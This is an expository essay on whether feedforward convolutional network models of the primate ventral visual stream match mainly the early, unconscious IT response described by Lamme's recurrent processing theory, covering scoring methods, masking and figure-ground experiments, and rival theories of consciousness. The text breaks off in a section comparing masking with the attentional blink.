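# Feedforward models of the ventral visual stream and the recurrent processing theory of consciousness

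## Background: the visual areas, the networks and how the two are compared

The ventral visual stream is a chain of areas in the primate brain that supports object recognition. Its leading models are artificial neural networks trained to name the objects in photographs. Most of these networks are feedforward, meaning that signals run only from input to output. The brain's visual areas also send signals back, and according to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory (RPT), conscious seeing begins only with these returning signals. Which part of the brain's activity the networks match therefore matters for understanding consciousness as well as recognition.

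### The areas of the ventral stream

Signals from the retina pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain, then through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the stream. Most of the detailed evidence comes from macaque monkeys. Macaques recognise objects much as people do, and experimenters can record from many sites in their cortex while they look at pictures. *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* (Kar and DiCarlo, 2024) gives round figures for the central ten degrees of the visual field, about the width of a fist at arm's length. A neuron's receptive field is the region of the visual field in which a stimulus can change its firing.

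| Area | Typical latency after the image appears | Receptive field width | What drives the neurons well |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | about 50 ms | about 1° | edges and stripes at a particular angle |
| V2 | about 60 ms | about 2° | textures |
| V4 | about 70 ms | about 4° | curved contours |
| IT | about 90 ms | about 10° | complex shapes, including faces and bodies |

The last entry, IT, is the hardest to summarize. Studies using hand-picked pictures found IT cells that prefer faces or bodies, but large sets of natural images reveal far more mixed preferences, and a typical IT cell responds to many different objects. The population as a whole is easier to interpret than any one cell. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) points out that the ventral stream can only put information about an object that is already present in the retina into a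 more usable form. A weighted sum of the spike counts of a few hundred IT neurons is enough to tell which object is in view, even when the object changes position, size or background. The same kind of sum over neurons in earlier areas does much worse.

The latencies are rough averages. DiCarlo and colleagues estimate a lag of about 10 ms per area, and report that activity in much of IT distinguishes images by about 100 ms. *Oculomotor feature discrimination is cortically mediated*, a paper on the control of eye movements, lists reasons to treat absolute figures with caution: differences between animals, between waking and anaesthesia, between tasks, and in the contrast, size and position of the stimulus. Human data show the same order with a wide spread. *Characterizing Spatiotemporal Population Receptive Fields in Human Visual Cortex with fMRI* puts the peak of the response at about 50 to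 110 ms in V1 and about 80 to 200 ms in a late ventral area. Because these are times to peak, they should be later than the onset times in monkeys.

### Feedforward, lateral and feedback connections

A feedforward connection carries signals from an earlier area to a later one, such as from V1 to V2. Feedback connections run the other way, and lateral connections link neurons within a single area. Cortex has six layers, and anatomists can tell the direction of a connection between two areas from the layers it joins. Feedforward fibres leave the upper layers of one area and end in layer 4 of the next, while feedback fibres leave the lower layers and end above and below layer 4 in the earlier area.

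Recurrence means any loop, whether it runs through lateral or feedback connections. An experiment can therefore show recurrence in IT without showing that any signal has travelled back to V1.

The feedforward sweep is the first wave of activity from the eye up through the visual areas, before returning signals can have much effect. V2 starts to respond about 10 ms after V1, so its earliest feedback could in principle reach V1 before the wave reaches IT. DiCarlo and colleagues attribute the first IT activity to feedforward signals combined with processing inside each area, which could include lateral connections. In *Beyond the feedforward sweep*, Kreiman and Serre assign roughly the first 150 ms of vision to a mainly feedforward phase and what follows to feedback. They describe this split as an approximation, because cortex works continuously and only the balance between feedforward and feedback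 processing shifts. Kar and DiCarlo instead define the early part of the IT response as 90 to 120 ms and the late part as 150 to 200 ms, and they assign the interval between them to neither.

### How a convolutional network turns an image into features

The feedforward networks in these comparisons are mostly convolutional networks. The input image is a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The first layer has a set of small filters, each a patch of weights a few pixels wide. The network slides each filter across the image and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and sums the products. If the filter's weights go from negative on the left to positive on the right, the sum is large at vertical edges with dark on the left and light on the right. The network then sets sums below a threshold to zero and pools neighbouring values into one, for instance by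 keeping the largest. The output is a stack of maps, one per filter, that show where in the image each pattern occurs.

The next layer applies its own filters to that stack instead of the pixels, so its units respond to combinations of edges over a wider region. After several such layers, a unit may respond to something like an eye or a wheel almost anywhere in the picture. The final layer gives one number per object category. During training, the program uses a million or more labelled photographs to adjust all the weights until the right category tends to get the highest number. Nobody designs the intermediate patterns by hand. A layer's outputs for a given image are called its features, and researchers compare these features with the responses of neurons.

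The networks resemble the ventral stream partly because they were modelled on it. Kar and DiCarlo trace the design to recordings in V1, V2 and V4, which suggested a series of stages that each apply similar filters across the whole visual field.

Convolutional networks differ from the visual areas in how their responses unfold over time. Such a network computes its layers in order, but it computes each unit's output only once, directly from the layer below. A still photograph therefore yields one set of features, which stays the same however long the photograph remains. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) write in *Going in circles is the way forward* that these networks lack "meaningful dynamics". The absence of loops is only part of the reason. Even a purely feedforward circuit of living neurons would approach its final response gradually, because electric charge and neurotransmitters take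 time to move.

A recurrent network has loops. Its activity at one step feeds into the next, so its state can change while the input stays fixed. Running it for longer does more computation with the same parts. For any fixed number of steps, a programmer can rewrite ("unroll") it as a deeper feedforward network with the same output.

### Predicting neurons by regression

A network layer may have a few thousand features, none of which obviously corresponds to the single site an electrode records in IT. Researchers usually test whether some weighted sum of the features matches the site's responses.

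Kar et al. (2019), whose recordings supply much of the evidence on timing, showed the same images to monkeys and to networks. They took the features for every image from one layer and compressed them to 1,000 numbers. Using half of the images, they fitted a regression for each site, which finds the weights that bring the sum closest to the site's actual responses. Then they froze the weights and predicted the responses to the other half. Testing on held-out images is essential. The whole set had about 1,300 images, so with 1,000 features and some 660 images to fit, an unrestrained regression could reproduce every response perfectly, noise included, and have learned nothing. (Kar et al. also restrained theirs, by having it work with only 20 combinations of features.)

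The comparison must also be corrected for noise, because a neuron responds somewhat differently each time the same picture appears, and a model that receives only the picture cannot predict those differences. To measure them, experimenters show each image many times, split the repeats into two halves, average each half and correlate the two sets of averages across images. Each half contains only half of the data, so they adjust the correlation r upward with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r). A correlation of 0.54 between the halves becomes a reliability of 0.70. The model's predictions also have limited reliability, because the regression weights were fitted to noisy responses and would differ slightly if fitted to another set of repeats.

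The score is then

explained variance = (correlation between prediction and response)² ÷ (reliability of the response × reliability of the prediction).

Suppose a model's predictions correlate with the responses at one recording site at 0.5, and the reliabilities are 0.7 for the responses and 0.9 for the predictions. The squared correlation is 0.25 and the product of the reliabilities is 0.63, so the corrected score is 0.25/0.63, or about 40 per cent. Without the correction, the model would appear to explain 25 per cent of the variance. The published figure for a network is usually the median over all recording sites.

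Correcting for noise can inflate a model's score. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, analysed the common ways of estimating the noise ceiling, the best score that noise allows any model to reach. They found that existing methods can set the ceiling too low, which makes a score divided by it too high. They also repeat a warning against the common mistake of treating split-half reliability as the limit on the correlation. Reliability limits the variance a model can explain, and the limit on the correlation is the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.7, the best possible correlation is about 0.84, so dividing by 0.7 gives too high a score.

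A regression score also depends on details of a network that have little to do with what it computes. Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks networks by their match to neural and behavioural data, includes a test on 168 IT sites and 3,200 object images, which it splits into ten parts for fitting and testing. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a way to alter a network's weights without changing its function. Altering one network this way raised its score on held-out images from 0.546 to 0.627. Its architecture, training objective and data stayed the same, so a gap of a few hundredths between two networks is weak evidence that one design is more like the brain.

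### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does without the regression. It asks whether two systems treat the same pairs of images as alike. For each system the analyst takes the whole pattern of activity that each image evokes and computes a distance between every two patterns, often one minus their correlation. With three images there are three distances. The numbers here are invented:

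| Pair of images | Distance in IT | Distance in the network |
|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| cat and car | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| dog and car | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Both systems place the cat and the dog closest together, but they differ on which of the two is further from the car. Of the three possible comparisons between distances, two come out in the same order in both systems and one in the opposite order, so the rank correlation is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A set of 96 images yields 4,560 distances, which makes the correlation correspondingly more informative.

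Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, chose RSA because some of their models had millions of units, and fitting a regression would have required a great deal of extra data. RSA can test a finished network on a single set of images, and it can compare a network with a human brain scan as easily as with electrode recordings from a monkey. But plain RSA does not reweight the units, so a network that contains the right features in the wrong proportions scores badly, whereas a regression would adjust those proportions.

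### What an average over 100 milliseconds hides

Both methods need one number per neuron per image, usually a count of spikes over a window. According to Kar and DiCarlo, the typical window for these tests runs from 70 to 170 ms after the image appears. IT begins to respond at about 90 or 100 ms, so the count covers roughly the first 70 or 80 ms of its response and mixes the feedforward sweep with any feedback that has arrived by then.

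A neuron might fire at 80 spikes per second to one image in the first half of the window and at 20 in the second half, and do the reverse for another image. Its average is 50 for both. Capturing the early difference exactly would not raise a network's score, and a network that gave the two images the same value would look correct. RSA also misses the difference, because the distance between two identical averages is zero.

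Researchers had reasonable grounds to average responses over time. Spike counts over short windows are noisy, and the studies that DiCarlo and colleagues reviewed in 2012 found that dividing the response into windows under 50 ms gave little more information about the object than a single 200 ms window. But that result concerns the total information an observer can read out, and the pattern that carries it could still change during the response. To look for such a change, Kar et al. repeated the regression in successive 10 ms bins, using the network's fixed features as predictors each time, and found that the fit fell as the response went on. Averaging is still normal practice. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), for example, compares 162 networks with time-averaged IT responses to 22,248 images.

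### How trained networks became the leading models of IT

Before 2012, neuroscientists had models of the ventral stream that were based on its anatomy but could not recognise objects in difficult photographs. Then convolutional networks trained on large sets of labelled images began to approach human accuracy, and in 2014 two groups reported that the same networks resembled IT.

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in monkey IT while the animals viewed 5,760 images of objects on cluttered backgrounds. They then tested thousands of candidate networks on the same images. Networks that classified the objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better, with a correlation of 0.55 among networks with randomly drawn settings and 0.78 among networks optimised for classification.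 The researchers then built a four-layer network that matched human accuracy on the task. Its top layer explained 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and its middle layers predicted V4 responses well. They used neural data only to fit the final regression, not to build the network.

If IT neurons signal categories, any good classifier would predict their responses. To test whether this explained the network's success, Yamins and colleagues compared it with a hypothetical model that contained only the correct category of every image. That model predicted the responses better than chance but clearly worse than the network did, so the network's features captured something about the images beyond their labels.

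Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte found a compatible result using RSA on human scans as well as monkey recordings. Of 37 model representations, those of a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labelled images came closest to IT. Unlike IT, models that had learned without labels did not group human faces with animal faces or separate living things from objects. Even the best network layer fell short of the noise ceiling, which the researchers reached only after recombining the network's features to sharpen those category divisions.

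Models have since improved more slowly than the early results suggested they would. Kar and DiCarlo reported in 2024 that the best models explained 50 to 60 per cent of the explainable variance in V4 and IT. Among the most accurate networks, higher accuracy also no longer brings a better fit. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) covers 135 networks and finds that the ones more accurate on ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs, predict IT neurons less well. Even so, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026), in *Better, But Not Sufficient*, still describe feedforward networks trained on still images as the dominant models of the ventral stream.

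### Masking, experience and report

None of these comparisons measures whether the monkey or the person saw anything. Experiments on awareness need a way to keep an image from being seen while it still reaches the brain. A common method is backward masking, in which the experimenter flashes an image and follows it with a second pattern, the mask, often some form of visual noise. Kreiman and Serre give about 50 to 100 ms as the usual interval between the two onsets. With the right timing, people may report the mask and deny that anything came before it.

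The mask is usually thought to interfere with recurrent signals about the image after the image's feedforward sweep has passed. Recordings show that the first selective responses along the ventral stream survive a mask. It is less certain that the mask works by interrupting recurrence, and Kreiman and Serre cite a published objection to this claim. They also note that a masked image may support fast recognition without reaching consciousness, so a correct answer in a recognition task does not establish that the participant consciously saw the image.

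A person's denial that they saw something also doesn't establish that they didn't experience it. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness, what it is like to see something, from access consciousness, the availability of what one sees for reasoning, speech and action. Someone who glances at a full bookshelf can name perhaps three titles afterwards. They may have experienced the other spines too but forgotten them before they could report them, or they may have experienced only three titles and a blur. Their answers fit either account. The evidence from monkeys is even more indirect. A trained eye movement towards one of two pictures shows that information about the object guided a choice, and some recordings come from animals that simply watch and report nothing.

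If feedforward networks mainly match the first wave of activity in IT, and that wave is unconscious, then their known similarity to the brain is a similarity to unconscious processing. How strong is the evidence for each condition, and how much does it weaken the claim that a network resembles the brain in a way that matters for consciousness?

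## What recurrent processing theory says about the first wave of activity

The claim that the first wave of activity is unconscious came from a review of how quickly visual neurons respond. In *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, Lamme and Roelfsema (2000) observed that an image rapidly activates many visual areas, and that the neurons' tuning then changes as lateral and feedback signals reach them. They treated the first wave, or feedforward sweep, and the recurrent processing that follows as two modes of vision. The feedforward sweep detects combinations of features for which the brain has fixed wiring, but it is "probably incapable of yielding visual awareness". They wrote that in many cases recurrent processing has to group an object's features before the object can enter consciousness.

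Lamme's later texts mostly drop the "probably" and the "in many cases". His newest statement is in Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025), *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, in which proponents of five theories each explain their own theory. Lamme writes there that the feedforward sweep stays unconscious however far into the brain it travels, and that recurrence within visual cortex might already be enough for a conscious percept.

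### Four stages

Lamme sorts the brain's response to an image by how far the activity spreads and by whether it involves loops. That gives four stages.

| | Within visual areas | Reaching frontal areas |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedforward only** | Stage 1, until about 100 ms: neurons extract features such as colour, orientation and motion. Unconscious. | Stage 2, at about 200 ms: the sweep may reach frontal areas that prepare actions. Unconscious. |
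| **Recurrent** | Stage 3, also starting at about 200 ms: later and earlier visual areas exchange signals. Conscious, though the person may be unable to report it. | Stage 4, afterwards: much of the brain interacts. Conscious and available to memory and report. |

Whether the activity is conscious depends on recurrence, while attention determines how far it spreads. An image can therefore influence a motor area without being seen, and a person can see an object but be unable to mention it because the activity never reaches the necessary frontal systems. Lamme calls stages 3 and 4 "seeing" and "knowing", a contrast he also discusses in *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018).

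Lamme's timings vary between texts. In 2006 he allowed about 10 ms per level and 100 to 150 ms for the sweep to reach the whole brain, which is earlier than the 200 ms he now gives for frontal areas. These differences matter when mapping the stages onto recordings from IT. Kar and DiCarlo's early window, 90 to 120 ms, falls roughly within the sweep on any of Lamme's figures. Their late window, 150 to 200 ms, ends at about the time local recurrence begins in his latest statement. Lamme also counts lateral connections as recurrent, so even the first IT response may not be purely feedforward in his sense. In his theory, activity is unconscious because of the route the signals take, and a time window is only a rough guide to that route.

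Lamme is less definite about how much recurrence consciousness requires. He once held that feedback had to return all the way to V1, but has since dropped that condition. Some loops stay active in deeply unconscious people, and the spinal cord has loops too, so recurrence alone can't be enough. Lamme calls this the "missing ingredient" problem. *Is it all about distance, or time?*, a chapter of his essay *The crack of dawn* (2015), ties consciousness to how far recurrent interactions extend across the brain and how long they last. He cites a study of brain-damaged patients in which information shared between sites at least 10 cm apart distinguished minimally conscious patients from vegetative ones. But he leaves the required extent open, and Mudrik and colleagues still ask whether a loop between V1 and V2 would be enough or whether it must include the whole visual system up to IT.

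### Why Lamme does not require a report

Lamme argues against using report as the standard of evidence in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006). He begins with split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the fibres between the two hemispheres. When such a patient looks straight ahead and an object appears on the left, only the right hemisphere processes it, and that hemisphere cannot speak. The patient says they saw nothing, but many of these patients can draw the object with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls.

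Whether we conclude that the patient saw the stimulus depends on whether we trust the speech or the drawing, and more behavioural tests of the same sort won't settle which to trust. Lamme proposes starting from cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as a clear picture that someone describes and a deeply masked one that nobody detects. The neural difference between these cases can then be used to decide the disputed ones.

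An experiment with monkeys led Lamme to propose recurrence as that difference. He, Supèr and Spekreijse recorded from V1 while the monkeys indicated whether a figure was present. When the researchers added more trials without a figure, the monkeys became more reluctant to report one, but recurrent signals still appeared when they failed to report a figure that was present. Lamme concluded that the monkeys had seen these figures but applied a stricter standard for reporting them. Someone who measures consciousness by report would instead conclude that recurrent signals can occur without seeing.

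The human evidence has the same ambiguity. If an array of objects appears twice with one object changed, people often miss the change. But if a cue shown between the two displays points to that object, they can recognise what was replaced. The first display must have left a detailed trace, which the second display normally overwrites, so Lamme calls the failure one of memory, not perception. In *How neuroscience will change our view on consciousness* (2010), he concludes that we see much more than we think. But the trace might have been unconscious until the cue arrived. Stanislas Dehaene, who developed the rival global workspace theory, says that late cues can make an otherwise invisible stimulus conscious hundreds of milliseconds after it appeared.

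Lamme acknowledges that he struggles to persuade colleagues that people consciously see things they sincerely deny seeing. He replies that intuition has also proved wrong in physics. Stephen Fleming, who works on higher-order theories of consciousness, objects to the comparison because a theory that departs too far from what people take their experience to be may no longer be about experience.

### Categories without seeing

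If report can't mark the boundary, perhaps the work that vision does can. Lamme (2020), in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, goes through the known visual functions and asks which of them continue when a person does not see the image. (The paper has four "stages" of its own, but those are degrees of visibility, from an image nobody can detect to one the viewer sees and attends to.)

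Neurons still extract features and categorise objects under anaesthesia and masking. Masking prevents grouping and the separation of figure from ground, but both continue when a person's attention is elsewhere. Some functions do not fit clearly into either group. In the Kanizsa illusion, three disks with wedges cut out make people see a triangle whose edges are not there, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the brain constructs that triangle when the disks are invisible.

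Lamme has studied figure-ground separation more than any other function. A test image might show a square patch of short lines tilted one way on a background of lines tilted the other way. A V1 neuron's receptive field may cover only one line, which looks the same whether it belongs to the square or the background. The neuron can respond to the line's tilt at once, but its response can depend on which surface the line belongs to only after information has traveled about 20 mm across visual cortex through lateral and feedback connections. Lamme treats this later, context-dependent part of the response as a sign that the viewer consciously sees the figure.

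In recurrent processing theory, recognising a face counts as unconscious processing, as does detecting a tilted line. *Categorization*, another chapter of the 2015 essay, gives the reasons. Most visual neurons are as selective in anaesthetised animals as in waking ones. A masked digit 7, which the participant does not see, can speed up or slow down a decision about whether the next digit is above or below 5. Lamme compares a face-selective cell to a photodiode because it signals whether a face is present, regardless of the face's colour, size or identity. Consciously seeing a face means taking in all of these together.

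The photodiode comparison is too simple for IT as a whole, because a typical IT cell responds to many different objects. The division is still relevant to artificial networks, since researchers train the standard feedforward models of IT to categorise photographs. On Lamme's account, these networks would resemble unconscious vision in the task they perform, regardless of any match in timing.

Face cells also show how categorisation might develop into more detailed processing. Their first spikes distinguish faces from other objects but are much the same for all faces. *The function of conscious vision* (from the same essay) reports that the cells begin to distinguish viewpoints and emotional expressions about 50 ms later. Responses that identify a person from any angle come later still, with a delay of about 200 ms. Lamme attributes the added detail to recurrent interactions that the cells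 have set up by then.

The delay alone does not establish that the later activity comes from feedback. In 2025 Lamme pointed out that parallel feedforward pathways running at different speeds, or a slow arousal signal from below the cortex, could mimic feedback. He answers that lesion experiments in monkeys have confirmed that the signals on which he based the theory come from feedback. Those signals are contextual, like the figure-ground response, and do not include the later responses of face cells.

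A plain black line on a white page is harder for Lamme's theory to explain. V1 neurons can detect the line and its angle within a few spikes, and there seems to be nothing to group, so it is unclear why anyone would see it consciously. Lamme's main answer is that neurons in many areas represent the line, each at its own spatial scale, and that only recurrent interactions combine these representations into one precise line with a colour, a depth and a relation to its background. Masks hide lines more easily than faces, which he takes as a sign that seeing a line needs more processing than one would expect. He also mentions blindsight, in which people with damage to V1 deny seeing anything in part of the visual field but can still guess a line's angle there at better than chance, though less accurately than people who see it. A weaker signal could explain this just as well as a missing step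 of integration. And if even a single line needs integrating, it is hard to think of an image that could show conscious seeing without integration.

### Where other theories put the start of consciousness

Global workspace theory and higher-order theories both require more than recurrence in visual cortex. According to Dehaene, an image becomes conscious when a widespread network that includes prefrontal and parietal neurons suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain, in a state that lasts about 100 to 200 ms. This is Lamme's stage 4. For Dehaene, recurrence confined to visual areas is at most "preconscious", meaning that the information could become conscious if the person attended to it. In higher-order theories, a visual representation becomes conscious only when another representation monitors it, for instance by tracking how reliable it is. Lamme replies that both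 kinds of theory explain how people gain access to a percept but not why it is unified, because visual cortex has already combined the features before a workspace or a monitor is involved. He adds that if consciousness merged everything a person knows into one state, knowing that a picture is an illusion should make the illusion go away, and it doesn't. Dehaene answers that a theory of consciousness has to explain what separates conscious from unconscious perceptual organisation, not perceptual organisation itself. Lamme concedes that the dispute has become "almost a matter of taste".

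Lamme, Dehaene and higher-order theorists all hold that the first wave of activity is not enough for conscious vision. Dehaene classes feedforward activity as unconscious if it fails to trigger a broadcast, and higher-order theorists hold that a visual representation is unconscious if nothing monitors it. The three camps disagree about the later activity in visual cortex, which only Lamme considers sufficient for consciousness.

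A reply to Lamme, *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010), argues that people may consciously perceive the gist of a scene through feedforward processing alone, and that recurrent processing in visual cortex also occurs for objects people do not see. Lamme's view has since lost support. Kozuch, in *A new low*, attributes this partly to evidence against it, but notes that competing theories now face contrary evidence too.

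### Three readings of "recurrence"

Even someone who accepts recurrent processing theory needs to know what recurrence contributes before applying the theory to an artificial network. Lamme's texts can be interpreted in three ways on this point.

On the **loop reading**, the physical circuit matters. Lamme suggested in 2006 that one could define consciousness as recurrent processing, partly because connected neurons in a loop are active at the same time, which triggers the changes in synapses that underlie learning. *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* extends the hypothesis to systems of any kind, so that a system is conscious if and only if it feeds information back from later to earlier stages. Under this hypothesis, a feedforward network is unconscious because of its wiring, however well it performs. A recurrent network seems to meet the criterion, although on an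 ordinary computer the loop exists in the program while the chip carries out one operation after another.

On the **computation reading**, recurrence matters because of what the loop does, which is to repeatedly revise earlier results using later ones. Unrolling a recurrent network into a feedforward one preserves those operations and their order, so the feedforward copy should count equally. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2018) objected to recurrence-based theories because feedforward networks can reproduce what recurrent ones do.

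On the **organisation reading**, recurrence matters because of the functions it carries out. In the summary table they prepared for Mudrik and colleagues, proponents of recurrent processing theory list it as a form of functionalism, the view that a state is conscious because of what it does. They add that recurrent interactions "happen to" mediate the relevant functions in most brains. A network would then have to group features, separate figure from ground and integrate the result, and whether it used loops to do so would be secondary.

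| Network | Loop reading | Computation reading | Organisation reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network that only names objects | no | no | no |
| Recurrent network that only names objects | yes | yes | no |
| Unrolled copy of that recurrent network | no | yes | no |
| Feedforward network that separates figure from ground | no | no | perhaps |

A "yes" means that the network has the feature in question, but because of the missing ingredient, it does not follow that the network is conscious. The "perhaps" reflects a restriction in *The function of conscious vision*, where Lamme holds that a representation becomes conscious only when no single dedicated mechanism can produce it, so several have to interact. A network with a fixed, trained detector for figures might not meet this condition.

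### The argument about feedforward networks

Applied to the models of IT, the theory yields a short argument:

1. Feedforward networks match mainly the early response of IT.
2. The early response of IT is unconscious.
3. Therefore, feedforward networks match mainly unconscious processing.

Researchers have to test Premise 1 with neural recordings. They have to score the same networks on the same neurons and images in each time window, and correct each score for the noise in that window, since late responses may be less repeatable than early ones. The fall in the score also has to be larger than the shifts that irrelevant details of a network can cause.

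To support premise 2, experiments have to show that early activity occurs even when people do not see the image, which researchers usually test with masking or anaesthesia. They also have to show that little recurrence has occurred by the end of the early window. The premise can be true even if early activity matters to experience. Lamme notes that the eye is necessary for seeing, although an isolated eyeball sees nothing, and he says the same of orientation-selective cells in V1. The features extracted in the sweep may later become part of what a person consciously sees.

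Even if feedforward networks match unconscious processing, it takes considerably more evidence to conclude that a recurrent model that matches the later responses of IT resembles conscious vision. Premise 2 requires only that recurrence be necessary for seeing, which workspace and higher-order theorists can largely accept. The conclusion about recurrent models requires recurrence in visual cortex to be sufficient, or nearly so, which those theorists reject. It also requires the late responses to come from recurrence and not from slow feedforward pathways or arousal. To test this, experimenters would have to block the feedback and check whether those responses change.

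The three readings then require different tests of the model itself. The organisation reading requires checking whether the model groups and separates objects as people do. The computation reading requires comparing its successive steps with those of the brain. The loop reading requires only inspecting the model's wiring, and a close match to the late responses would add no evidence.

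## Experiments on awareness that record or disrupt feedback

Evidence that the first wave of activity is unconscious comes mainly from experiments in which people or monkeys fail to see a picture while researchers record from their visual cortex. If the early response stays the same and only the later one disappears, the early response can't be enough for seeing. Other experiments disrupt feedback by removing cortex, applying magnetic pulses or giving drugs.

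### A late signal in monkey V1

Much of the monkey evidence comes from experiments with Lamme's textured square. *Integration*, another chapter of Lamme's 2015 essay, reports that for about 100 ms after the picture appears, a V1 neuron responds identically whether the lines in its receptive field belong to the square or to the background. After that, it fires more strongly if they belong to the square.

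This difference, the figure-ground signal, changes with how the whole scene looks. In one version of the experiment, depth cues made the same patch of texture look like a square floating in front of a hollow or like background seen through a frame. The neurons fired more when the patch looked like a figure.

A single cell therefore provides two measurements: its early preference for one tilt over another and the later figure-ground signal. Lamme and colleagues made the square invisible in several ways and checked which measurement changed.

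In 1998 Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse reported that anaesthesia abolished the figure-ground signal but left the same neurons' selectivity for tilt and motion intact. But anaesthetics do much more than block feedback, and they do not remove every effect of context. Nothdurft, Gallant and Van Essen recorded from 146 V1 cells in anaesthetised macaques and compared their responses to a single line and to the same line inside a texture. Long-range contextual effects disappear under anaesthesia, but Lamme counts this work as evidence that contextual effects survive over short distances, barely beyond the receptive field.

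The choice of drug and brain area may matter too. *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches by V4 neurons* reports a weak figure-ground signal in V4 of monkeys given fentanyl, which relieves pain without causing loss of consciousness. Those animals may have been conscious, so the result does not contradict Lamme's. The timing fits his account less well, because the signal began at 79 ms and V4 neurons typically start to respond at about 70 ms, which leaves little time for feedback from later areas. Some separation of figure from ground may therefore be present close to the first wave.

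For *Masking interrupts figure-ground signals in V1* (2002), Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse trained awake monkeys to look towards a square that appeared to the left or right of centre. A mask of randomly placed textured squares followed it. When the mask came 50 ms or less after the square, the monkeys chose the correct side no more often than chance. At longer intervals their performance quickly rose to its maximum. The figure-ground signal was also absent at intervals up to 50 ms and grew at longer ones. At the short intervals the neurons still responded vigorously, and still responded more to one tilt than to another.

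Chance performance is a strict standard of invisibility, because the animals could not even guess where the square was. But it leaves open whether the mask removed the signal and the percept together or merely weakened the stimulus and so damaged both.

*Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* (2001) avoids this problem because the picture was the same whether or not the monkey responded to it. Supèr and colleagues had monkeys move their eyes to a textured figure, or keep looking at the centre if there was none. There was no figure on 20 per cent of trials. On about 8 per cent of trials with a figure, the monkeys kept looking at the centre anyway. V1 activity later than 100 ms carried no figure-ground signal on those trials, although it did when the monkeys responded.

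A monkey could also miss a figure because of a lapse in attention or motivation, either of which might weaken late V1 activity without determining what the animal sees. When monkeys become reluctant to respond, the late signal still appears when they miss a figure, and Lamme treats these misses as failures to report the figure, not to see it. The two results are consistent if some misses are failures to see and others are failures to report. But if researchers use the late signal to tell these apart, the same trials can't also be independent evidence that the signal accompanies seeing.

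### How a mask might interrupt feedback

A rough calculation suggests why 50 ms was the critical interval. Signals take about 50 ms to reach V1, so if the mask appears 50 ms after the square, V1 starts responding to the mask about 100 ms after the square appeared. The figure-ground signal would begin at that same time, so feedback about the square would return to neurons already responding to the mask. With a longer interval, the figure-ground signal has time to develop before V1 responds to the mask.

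Di Lollo, Enns and Rensink based a general theory of masking on a mismatch between feedback and the current activity in earlier areas. They briefly showed a target together with a mask, then left the mask alone on the screen. People often failed to see the target even though no new pattern followed it, which is hard to explain if masking depends on a later signal catching up with an earlier one. In their computer model, later areas send a representation of the target back to earlier areas, where the continuing activity now reflects only the mask, and the mask replaces the target in perception. They also found an earlier masking process that depends on physical factors such as the brightness to which the eyes have adapted, so their theory does not attribute all masking to feedback.

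*Masking of Figure-Ground Texture and Single Targets by Surround Inhibition* (Supèr and Romeo, 2012), whose first author also led the 2001 recordings, proposed a different mechanism for masking. Visual neurons fire a burst of spikes when a pattern appears and another when it disappears, and active neurons inhibit their neighbours. In the paper's simulation, the mask's bursts inhibit the cells that respond to the target. The model reproduces several published results, including forward masking, in which the mask comes before the target. Interrupted feedback does not easily explain forward masking, because the target has not yet appeared when the mask does.

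The dispute over how masks work matters little for the claim that the first wave is unconscious, because early V1 responses survived even when the mask left the monkeys guessing. It matters more for the claim that the monkeys failed to see because feedback was missing. If a mask suppresses later activity by local inhibition, that inhibition could explain both the loss of seeing and the loss of the figure-ground signal, and masking would provide little evidence about feedback in particular.

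### Invisible faces

Researchers usually cannot record from single neurons in humans. Electroencephalography (EEG) instead measures voltages on the scalp, which gives good timing but shows only roughly where in the brain the signals arise. In 2007 Fahrenfort and colleagues masked textured figures and found the same pattern in human EEG as in monkey V1. When masking made the figure invisible, the figure-ground signal also disappeared.

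A later experiment by the same group, also described in *Integration*, is closer to the networks' task because it used faces. It showed each eye a picture of a face defined only by differences in the tilt of short lines. The lines had opposite tilts in the two eyes, so when the brain combined the pictures, every line became a small cross and the face vanished. Other combinations of tilts left the face visible.

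The fusiform face area, a face-selective region in the human ventral stream, distinguished faces from other patterns equally well whether the faces were visible or invisible. A classifier (a program that learns to identify categories from patterns of brain activity) could recognise invisible faces after it was trained on responses to visible ones, and the reverse. But when people saw the face, activity in the face area was more closely coupled to activity in earlier visual areas, and the EEG contained more synchronised rhythms and a figure-ground signal.

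This is good evidence that the brain can categorise an object the person does not see. The evidence about recurrence is weaker, because activity in two areas can rise and fall together without either driving the other. Functional MRI also can't show when the face area distinguished faces from other patterns, because it tracks changes in blood flow over seconds and cannot separate the area's first 30 ms of activity from the next 100 ms.

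### Masking compared with inattention

The attentional blink, like masking, can make people miss a picture. When two targets appear in a rapid stream, people attending to the first often miss the second if it follows by a few hundred milliseconds. If the brain needs recurrent processing only to build a percept, and attention only to report it, masking should destroy the recurrent signal, but the attentional blink should leave it intact.

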